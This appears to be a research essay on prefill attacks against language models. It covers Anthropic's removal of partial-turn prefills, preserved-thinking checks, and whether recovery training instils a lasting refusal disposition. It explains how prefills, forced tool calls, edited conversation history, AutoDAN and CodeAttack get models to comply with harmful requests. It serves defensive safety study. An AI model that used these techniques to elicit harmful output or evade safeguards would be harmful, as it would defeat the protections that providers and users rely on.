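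Developers can write the opening of an answer to stop the model from needlessly refusing a harmless question, but attackers can use the same kind of opening to make it answer a harmful one. Anthropic says Claude has become much better at refusing only when appropriate, so a clear request should be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how often the model still refuses wrongly, and developers whose harmless requests are refused can no longer simply write the opening themselves.

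### Why asking for an opening is safer than writing it

Several of the replacements turn text that the developer used to impose into text that the developer requests. Let x be a harmful request, h a harmful opening, and i an instruction to begin with h. With a prefill, the chance of getting the rest of the harmful answer is

P(rest | x, h)

With the instruction, it is

P(h | x, i) × P(rest | x, i, h)

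A user who asks for a harmful opening instead of prefilling it needs the model to agree to write it, and even shallow alignment can make that unlikely. Suppose a model continues a harmful opening 60% of the time but writes that opening on request only 2% of the time. Prefilling then succeeds 60% of the time, while asking succeeds 1.2% of the time if the instruction doesn't change how the model continues.

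The same reasoning applies to a cut-off answer. When the harmful text is in the user's message, the model begins a new turn and has another chance to refuse at the first token. Any-Depth Alignment gets a similar benefit by inserting the marker for a new turn partway through an answer.

Structured outputs may restore a little of developers' earlier control over the model's wording, because a schema can limit a field to a single value, which could in principle be a compliant phrase. How this affects the model's responses to harmful requests would need separate testing.

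### From recommendation to rejection

Anthropic was still expanding support for prefills in January 2025, when it allowed them in requests that also use tools. The next month it launched extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers. Its 2025 documentation said prefilling did not work in this mode.

Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model to reject partial-turn prefills. The API responds to them with a 400 error, the standard code for an invalid request. Anthropic's *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, the Chinese version of its release guide, lists the removal as a breaking change, one that can stop existing software from working. Claude Mythos Preview and later models such as Claude Fable 5 also reject these prefills. Developers can still add complete assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation.

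The release guide, release notes and migration advice give no reason for the removal. The migration advice does say that most uses no longer need prefills because models have become more capable and follow instructions better, but that only explains why customers can manage without the feature.

Some software that used prefill broke. In *Discourse AI*, a user of the forum software Discourse asked why an integration that had worked with Claude 4.5 now returned the message "This model does not support assistant message prefill." In June 2026, someone using Claude through Google's coding tool Antigravity reported the same error in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* and complained that more than 70% of requests would fail.

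ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, objected that prefilling was removed without a deprecation period to warn developers. Developers could avoid the change for a while by staying on an older model that still accepted prefills. ProAndMax's solution was a small program that turns each prefill into a system-prompt instruction to begin with the same words, which keeps old code running while letting the model decline.

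Older models are only a temporary alternative. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November.

Anthropic has restricted another way to control how a response begins. Some APIs let developers force a model to call a tool. Zou and colleagues found that this made Llama-3 comply with most harmful requests. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject forced tool calls, and the release notes don't explain that decision either.

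### Edited history and preserved thinking

Anthropic does give a reason for a later restriction, called preserved thinking. Its *Preserved thinking* says the purpose is to make distillation harder. Anthropic prohibits customers from training other models on Claude's output without permission, and it encrypts Claude's reasoning partly to keep it out of such training data. But a user who edited the conversation before a block of encrypted reasoning could get Claude to decrypt the block and print it. Anthropic worries that a model trained on this material could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

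The API now checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the API drop the affected blocks. In that case, the model continues without that reasoning, which Anthropic warns can greatly increase the number of tokens it writes.

The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse from them.

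Many of the edits software makes to a conversation are harmless, such as shortening old messages to save space, inserting a reminder or changing the available tools. Anthropic has added features for these cases, including summaries made by the API and tool changes that leave the earlier text intact. It also lets developers log failed checks on accounts where the rule does not yet apply, so they can find the affected code before it breaks.

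Preserved thinking does little against full-turn prefills, because a developer can drop the reasoning and keep the altered messages. If a developer invents a conversation with no reasoning blocks, the API seems to have nothing to check.

The check may still prevent one kind of attack. Suppose a user asks a harmless question, gets back encrypted reasoning that the request is acceptable, and then replaces the question with a harmful one. If the model relies on its earlier reasoning, as open-weight models often relied on injected reasoning, it might comply. The check would reject the altered request or remove the reasoning. Anthropic does not give this as a purpose of the change.

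Limits on what API users can submit can also make it harder for researchers to replicate each other's work. On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. If one group publishes a transcript and another replays it from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning, so the second group is no longer running the same experiment.

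### What removing prefills does for safety

Disallowing prefills takes effect at once and works for prefills of any length, whereas the protection from recovery training weakens as prefills grow longer. It also requires no new training, so it cannot make the model refuse harmless questions more often.

Barring API users from writing part of the model's answer doesn't stop people who run downloaded weights from doing so. It also doesn't stop prompts that get the model to write a harmful opening itself, or a bad start that the model makes on its own. In all these cases, safety depends on what the model does after the harmful beginning.

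Banning prefills can limit the consequences of this weakness, but it can also hide it. Anthropic kept partial-turn prefills for its own auditor, a language model that tests Claude in simulated conversations, because they helped a little in getting Claude to describe itself. But when scoring Opus 4.6, Anthropic told the grading model that behaviour after such prefills was not an opportunity for real-world misuse and should not count towards many of the scores. It also told the auditor to use fewer of them on every model it tested.

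That is reasonable for estimating what API customers can do, but less suitable for measuring how deep the model's alignment goes, because the same weakness could matter after an adversarial prompt or if someone stole the weights. It also complicates comparisons with older models. If the grader received this note only for Opus 4.6, as the system card's description suggests, some of the same behaviour would have counted against Opus 4.5. But elsewhere the card says all tested models had the same grading instructions, so the size of any effect is unclear.

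The published score covers full-turn prefills, on which Opus 4.6 did slightly better than Opus 4.5. Results described only as "susceptibility to prefills" are therefore hard to interpret for recent Claude models unless the developer says which kind of prefill it tested.

Anthropic has published some evidence that its models can recover from harmful prefills. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports from the system card that the model corrected course 96% of the time when Anthropic put harmful prefills into conversations about self-harm. The refusal rates measured for Claude Sonnet 4 were much lower, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A 4% failure rate still matters when a user can try repeatedly.

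### Options between open access and a ban

A provider could offer prefills only to approved accounts. Anthropic already limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, and researchers can apply for continued access to some retired models. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test an early version of Opus 4.6 before release. Including prefills in this kind of access would let outsiders test whether a model recovers from an unsafe opening, without making the feature available to everyone.

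Approval to use prefills has to depend on more than an account's age. Anthropic says that distillation campaigns can use thousands of fake accounts, and anyone planning an attack could create accounts early and wait. An approved company might also pass on prefills from its own customers. Anthropic introduced user profiles in October 2026 so that platforms can identify the customer behind each request, which lets Anthropic restrict that customer instead of the whole platform.

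A filter could check the prefill before the model continues it. This is easier than checking a streamed answer, because the whole prefill is available at once. A filter should catch a long passage of harmful instructions. But Bach and colleagues found that a short promise to help can also get a model to comply with a harmful request, and such a promise contains nothing harmful to detect. The filter would have to check the request too, and a second check would have to cover the continuation.

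Limiting the length of the text users can write would not help much, since a few harmful tokens can be enough to elicit a harmful answer. A list of approved openings, such as a brace or a formatting tag, would be safer, but structured outputs already cover most of its uses.

Training could make prefills safer to offer, particularly when combined with checks that run while the model writes. Recovery examples work best on short prefills, and the checks can look for harm later in the answer. This combination suits a hosted API because customers cannot switch the checks off. Inserting a new-turn marker worked well on Sonnet 4, but a provider would need to test it against attacks designed to defeat it before relying on it for general access.

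The remaining benefit of prefills to ordinary customers looks small compared with that risk, since without them customers would mainly lose exact continuation and a way around mistaken refusals. Safety testers, however, have no equivalent substitute for prefills. A provider could give independent testers restricted access with little added security risk, provided it checks who they are. The testers could then report partial-turn results that customers can no longer obtain themselves.

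## Does the training instil a lasting disposition or a longer learned pattern?

Recovery training seems to teach a model something broader than a memorised response to short harmful openings, but narrower and easier to remove than a general disposition to stop helping with harm. Trained models resist some attacks and prefill lengths absent from their training data. But on one Gemma model the training made no difference to a leading prompt attack, and brief harmless fine-tuning removed most of its effect on prefills. Few tests so far could distinguish a lasting disposition from a longer learned pattern.

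### Two explanations for the same refusal

The disposition hypothesis is that a model that breaks off a harmful answer and refuses has learned to stop whenever its internal states indicate that it is helping with harm. The pattern hypothesis is that the model has instead learned to write a refusal after text that resembles the harmful prefixes in its training data.

A simple formula makes the difference testable. Let H be how strongly the model's internal states indicate harm, and S how closely the text so far resembles the training prefixes, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that

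P(refuse) = σ(c + u·H + v·S)

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The disposition hypothesis makes u large and v close to zero, and the pattern hypothesis does the opposite. The table uses invented values, with c = −4 and u + v = 7:

| Text so far | Disposition (u = 7, v = 0) | Pattern (u = 0, v = 7) | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, resembles the training prefixes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
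| Harmful, in an unfamiliar form | 95% | 2% | 38% |
| Harmless, resembles the training prefixes | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Harmless, in an unfamiliar form | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The usual prefill test covers only the first row, where all three models look the same. The models differ in the middle rows, which researchers have tested much less.

Whether the behaviour lasts is a separate question from how broadly it applies. A model that responds to harm in every form could lose that ability after an hour of fine-tuning, while a narrow pattern could survive almost any further training.

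### What each hypothesis predicts

| Test | Disposition | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Longer harmful prefixes | Refusals continue while the model registers harm | Refusals fall as the text stops resembling the training prefixes |
| New wording or languages | Refusals carry over wherever the model understands the text | Refusals fall as the wording becomes less familiar |
| Code and tool calls | The model stops before a harmful step | The model carries on, because the text looks unlike the training prefixes |
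| Several turns | The model stops once the harmful aim is clear | The model stops only if a single answer resembles a training prefix |
| Later fine-tuning | Familiar and unfamiliar texts lose protection together | One kind of text can lose protection while another keeps it |
| Internal states | Changing the harm signal changes the refusal rate | Changing the harm signal has little effect if the text stays the same |

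Tool use may be a harder test than a new language. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal works differently when a model uses a tool, and cites 2025 research on a refusal direction shared across languages. A model might therefore stop a harmful answer in French, even if its recovery training included no French examples, but fail to stop the same harm in a tool call.

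The main evidence on conversations over several turns is the test in which people got the DeRTa model to comply with most harmful requests. The test doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway. Only the second would be evidence that the training didn't instil a lasting disposition.

### The argument for a learned pattern

Some support for the pattern hypothesis comes from *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. On this view, safety training makes existing refusals more likely but leaves the ability to write harmful text intact, so the protection is unlikely to extend to attacks outside the training data.

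The premise may be right, but the conclusion does not follow, because a disposition concerns when a model uses an ability, not whether it has one. If training made refusals more likely whenever the model detected harm, it would instil a disposition while changing only how the model uses its existing abilities. The paper also relies on studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning, which did not measure how widely refusals generalise.

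The next premise is that refusals become less likely as the harmful prefix gets longer. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues see this as a conflict between two kinds of training. In their account, ordinary instruction training rewards smooth continuations, while recovery training rewards a sudden break from the prefix, and instruction training has the stronger effect once the prefix is long enough.

However, their recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B still refused about half the time after 500 harmful tokens. If its training prefixes stopped at about 100 tokens, as in the original method, this result rules out a pattern that depends only on position in the answer.

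It does not rule out a pattern that depends on wording, because the fifth paragraph of a harmful answer may be worded much like the first. The fading is also consistent with a lasting disposition, because each additional harmful sentence makes another more likely, and this growing effect could outweigh a constant tendency to stop.

A third premise is that the training fails against new attacks. AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests against the recovery-trained Gemma model and 92% against the ordinary one. This result is harder to explain under the disposition hypothesis, because AutoDAN gets the model to write the harmful text itself, which gives the model many chances to stop. The information needed to stop was probably available, since a probe on the ordinary model's hidden states detected nearly all of these answers. On Llama-2, though, recovery training made prompt attacks much less successful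 on average.

Finally, the effect is easy to remove. Fifty steps of harmless fine-tuning undid most of the Gemma model's recovery from 100-token prefills. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds evidence that much of ordinary safety training is simple. It defines superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how it captures the causal relationships between them. The researchers extracted this knowledge from Llama-2-7B-Chat as an adjustment to the final choice of tokens. When they added the adjustment to a copy that fine-tuning had made unsafe, the copy became much safer.

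These results are stronger evidence against a lasting effect than against a disposition. Training could connect harm recognition to refusal in every kind of text, but the connection could still be too weak to survive a few more training steps. A better test of the pattern hypothesis would compare how quickly fine-tuning removes the model's ability to recover from familiar and unfamiliar texts.

### Signs of broader learning

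Resistance to attacks absent from training seems to be evidence of a lasting disposition. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama-2, for example, was also better at resisting GCG suffixes and unusual sampling settings. But those attacks change how the harmful answer begins, and the answer itself may still be ordinary English prose like the training prefixes, so S in the formula may still be high.

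CodeAttack is more informative because the harmful content appears inside a program. DeRTa's large gain against it would be surprising if the model had learned only to refuse after familiar prose. However, a general tendency to apologise, which would appear in the formula as a higher c, could also explain the gain.

Training on flawed beginnings can also make a model safer when nobody has prefilled its response. RECAP made reasoning models safer against disguised requests than plain reinforcement learning did, though a rival group found no gain on one model. *STAR-S* (2026) reports a similar effect. In this method, a model repeatedly trains on its own reasoning about safety rules, and some of that reasoning starts from a flawed passage. Without the flawed passages, the model gave more unsafe answers under jailbreak attacks. The researchers ran this test with the method's hints disabled, so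 the size of the effect may differ in the full system.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measures generalisation to new subjects more directly. The researchers labelled every training and test request with a category of harm. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training requests accounted for 14% of them in total, but for 39% of the test requests. A classifier could also tell the test requests from the training requests almost perfectly, so the two sets differed in more than their subjects. The harmful response rates, pooled over three models, were:

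| Categories | Ordinary DPO | Staged DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Common in training | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The paper emphasises that the rate of harmful answers fell most in the rare categories, by 22.2 percentage points compared with 12.1 in the others. Staged training removed almost the same proportion of harmful answers in both groups, about three quarters. That is still good evidence of transfer, because a pattern tied to the training subjects should have helped much less with the rare categories. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of the training requests, the rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

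These were direct requests, however, so the comparison shows that refusal spread to new subjects, but not that recovery did. The starting models had also had safety training before their refusals were removed, so they may still have represented malware as harmful. If so, the new training only had to reconnect that knowledge to refusal.

### Is the stated reasoning part of the cause?

Bach and colleagues report that safe answers with explicit safety reasoning rose from 9 to 196 out of 384 after training. They argue that the training strengthened the model's deliberation and didn't just teach it to refuse. If the model now refuses because it has reasoned about the harm, that would suggest a disposition. But the reasoning could be another learned pattern that accompanies refusals without causing them.

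Their counts allow a rough check. They show how often the answers were safe, with and without stated reasoning:

| Answers | Safe before training | Safe after training |
|---|---|---|
| With safety reasoning | 6% (9 of 145) | 85% (196 of 231) |
| Without safety reasoning | 3% (6 of 239) | 82% (125 of 153) |

After training, answers without reasoning were almost as safe as answers with it. If the training had made reasoning more common without changing how safe either kind of answer was, the share of safe answers would have risen from 3.9% to just 4.7%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from both kinds of answer becoming safer. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since the model may reason more about difficult requests, but it gives little support to the idea that stated reasoning caused the safety.

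The reasoning could also come from the 5,000 worked mathematics problems in the training data. Practice at writing out steps could make a model more likely to explain any decision, including a refusal.

Reasoning models provide further evidence that a model's answer can fail to match its stated reasons. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that these models separate safe from unsafe better in their final answers than in their intermediate reasoning. It warns that rewarding only the final answer, as RECAP does, may leave this mismatch in place. Its method, SARA, keeps RECAP's flawed prefills for half of the training data but also rewards the reasoning. RECAP models also stayed safe when Peng and colleagues wrote the models' entire chain of thought, so the models' safety cannot depend wholly on the reasons they write themselves.

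A model could learn a stock phrase by imitation and still become safer, because the phrase changes the probability of every later token. *RAPO* (2026) treats a sentence such as "Making a bomb is a harmful task" as an example that the model has placed in its own context. Once the model has labelled one thing as harmful, it is more likely to treat the request the same way. *SaRO* (2025) similarly suggests that training on safety reasoning helps through what the model writes as it answers, not by improving how it represents the request.

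Researchers could test whether a model's safety reasoning affects its refusals by deleting the reasoning, replacing it with neutral text of the same length, or reversing its verdict, then letting the model continue. If the refusal rate stayed the same, the reasoning would not be causing the refusals. If the rate changed, the reasoning would matter, but the model might only be responding to a phrase it had learned by rote.

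### What happens inside the model

Internal measurements can show whether refusal depends on a signal of harm. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) reports that prefilling the response with "Sure, here is" reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 100% to 3%. The model processes the request before the prefill, so the prefill cannot weaken the harm signal at the request's tokens. Kwon therefore examined what happened during the answer.

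Adding the harm direction to the answer's hidden states restored refusals in 42% of cases on new requests, compared with 13% for a random direction of the same size. Copying in states from the model's own refusals worked better, at 74%. The harm signal can evidently influence refusal even after a compliant opening, but adding it often fails to restore refusal.

Kwon also blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the prefill, which raised refusals by 21 percentage points. In a base model with no safety training, the same intervention cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A prefill therefore seems to work mainly through a language model's ordinary tendency to continue text, and much less by interfering with a safety mechanism.

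Recovery training could overcome this tendency by making the harm signal trigger a refusal, as the disposition hypothesis requires, or by making the model's continuation easier to interrupt. One of Kwon's controls shows that the second is possible. When he replaced the state at the start of the answer with an average state from harmless requests, refusals returned every time. The inserted state carried no signal of harm, but it interrupted the continuation, and the model went back to its usual response to the request. A late refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model stopped because of the harm in its answer.

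These experiments covered only the prefill and the next 18 tokens, mostly in one very small model. They also used ordinary chat models, so they show the problem recovery training has to solve but not how a trained model solves it.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found something similar further into an answer. In one example from Gemma-2, internal features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful continuation and became active when the researchers inserted the marker for a new turn. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) traces refusal to the persona a chat model has adopted, so the marker might restore refusal by restoring the role of assistant. If so, ordinary refusal depends partly on a cue about who is speaking, and recovery training has to make refusal work without that cue.

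Gemma-2 and Llama-2 still seem to recognise harm after fine-tuning on harmful answers, even though they no longer refuse. The probe on their hidden states still led to refusals after about 90% of harmful prefills for Gemma-2 and nearly all of them for Llama-2, so the hidden states still contained the information needed for a refusal.

A disposition built on this information might still be narrow. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared how models decide to refuse with how they make moral judgements. Transferring a wider range of moral information between a model's internal states changed its judgements more, but its refusals responded almost only to a single harm signal. A model could therefore judge an action wrong, for example because it is unfair, without becoming more likely to refuse to help with it.

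The most direct internal evidence about a recovery-trained model comes from the FlipAttack experiment on Gemma-2-9B, which suggested that the model still depended on a single refusal direction. But the two hypotheses disagree about whether harm or familiar wording normally activates that direction, and the experiment doesn't resolve this.

### A difference of degree

The formula allows any mixture of u and v, and real models probably have some of each. People also recognise harm partly through familiar signs. A pattern that covered every language, format and subject would be a disposition for most practical purposes. On this view, the useful questions are how widely the behaviour generalises, how often it interrupts harmless answers and how much additional training it survives.

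The difference matters even if it is one of degree. A developer who trains a pattern has to keep adding examples for new formats, while one who strengthens the model's response to harm may need few. A model that relies on wording will also wrongly stop partway through translating a threat or quoting an exploit, whereas a model that relies on harm should finish the answer.

The disposition hypothesis can also be too easy to defend. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when dropped, and someone could similarly claim that a model keeps its disposition to stop even when an attack prevents it from stopping. Because this defence can explain any failure, researchers have to say in advance which conditions should prevent the behaviour, and check that the model still detects harm in the cases where it fails to stop.

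### An experiment that would separate them

The experiment would start by training a model on recovery examples from a deliberately narrow range, such as English prose with prefixes of up to 100 tokens on a few kinds of harm. A second copy would get the same number of ordinary refusals. The researchers would then:

1. Write matched answers for each row of the first table, including harmful tool calls, harmful text in other languages, and harmless translations that contain the same alarming passage as a harmful answer.
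2. Use a probe to check that the model registers harm in the unfamiliar harmful texts. Without this check, a failure to recognise harm could look like a failure to act on it.
3. Cut each answer off at several lengths, let the model continue many times, and record how often it stops.
4. Strengthen or weaken the harm signal while leaving the text unchanged, and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same size.
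5. Repeat the measurements during a short run of harmless fine-tuning.

The fourth step has to change the harm signal, not the refusal direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which introduced DeepRefusal, defines the refusal direction by its effect on refusals, so removing it should stop refusals whether harm or familiar wording triggered them. That result would fit both hypotheses.

The disposition hypothesis predicts that the model will stop unfamiliar harmful answers, finish the harmless translations, and change its behaviour when the harm signal changes. If the model instead stops mainly after familiar wording, whatever the request, the pattern hypothesis is closer to the truth. If the results are mixed, the researchers could estimate u and v and use the fine-tuning run to see which falls faster.
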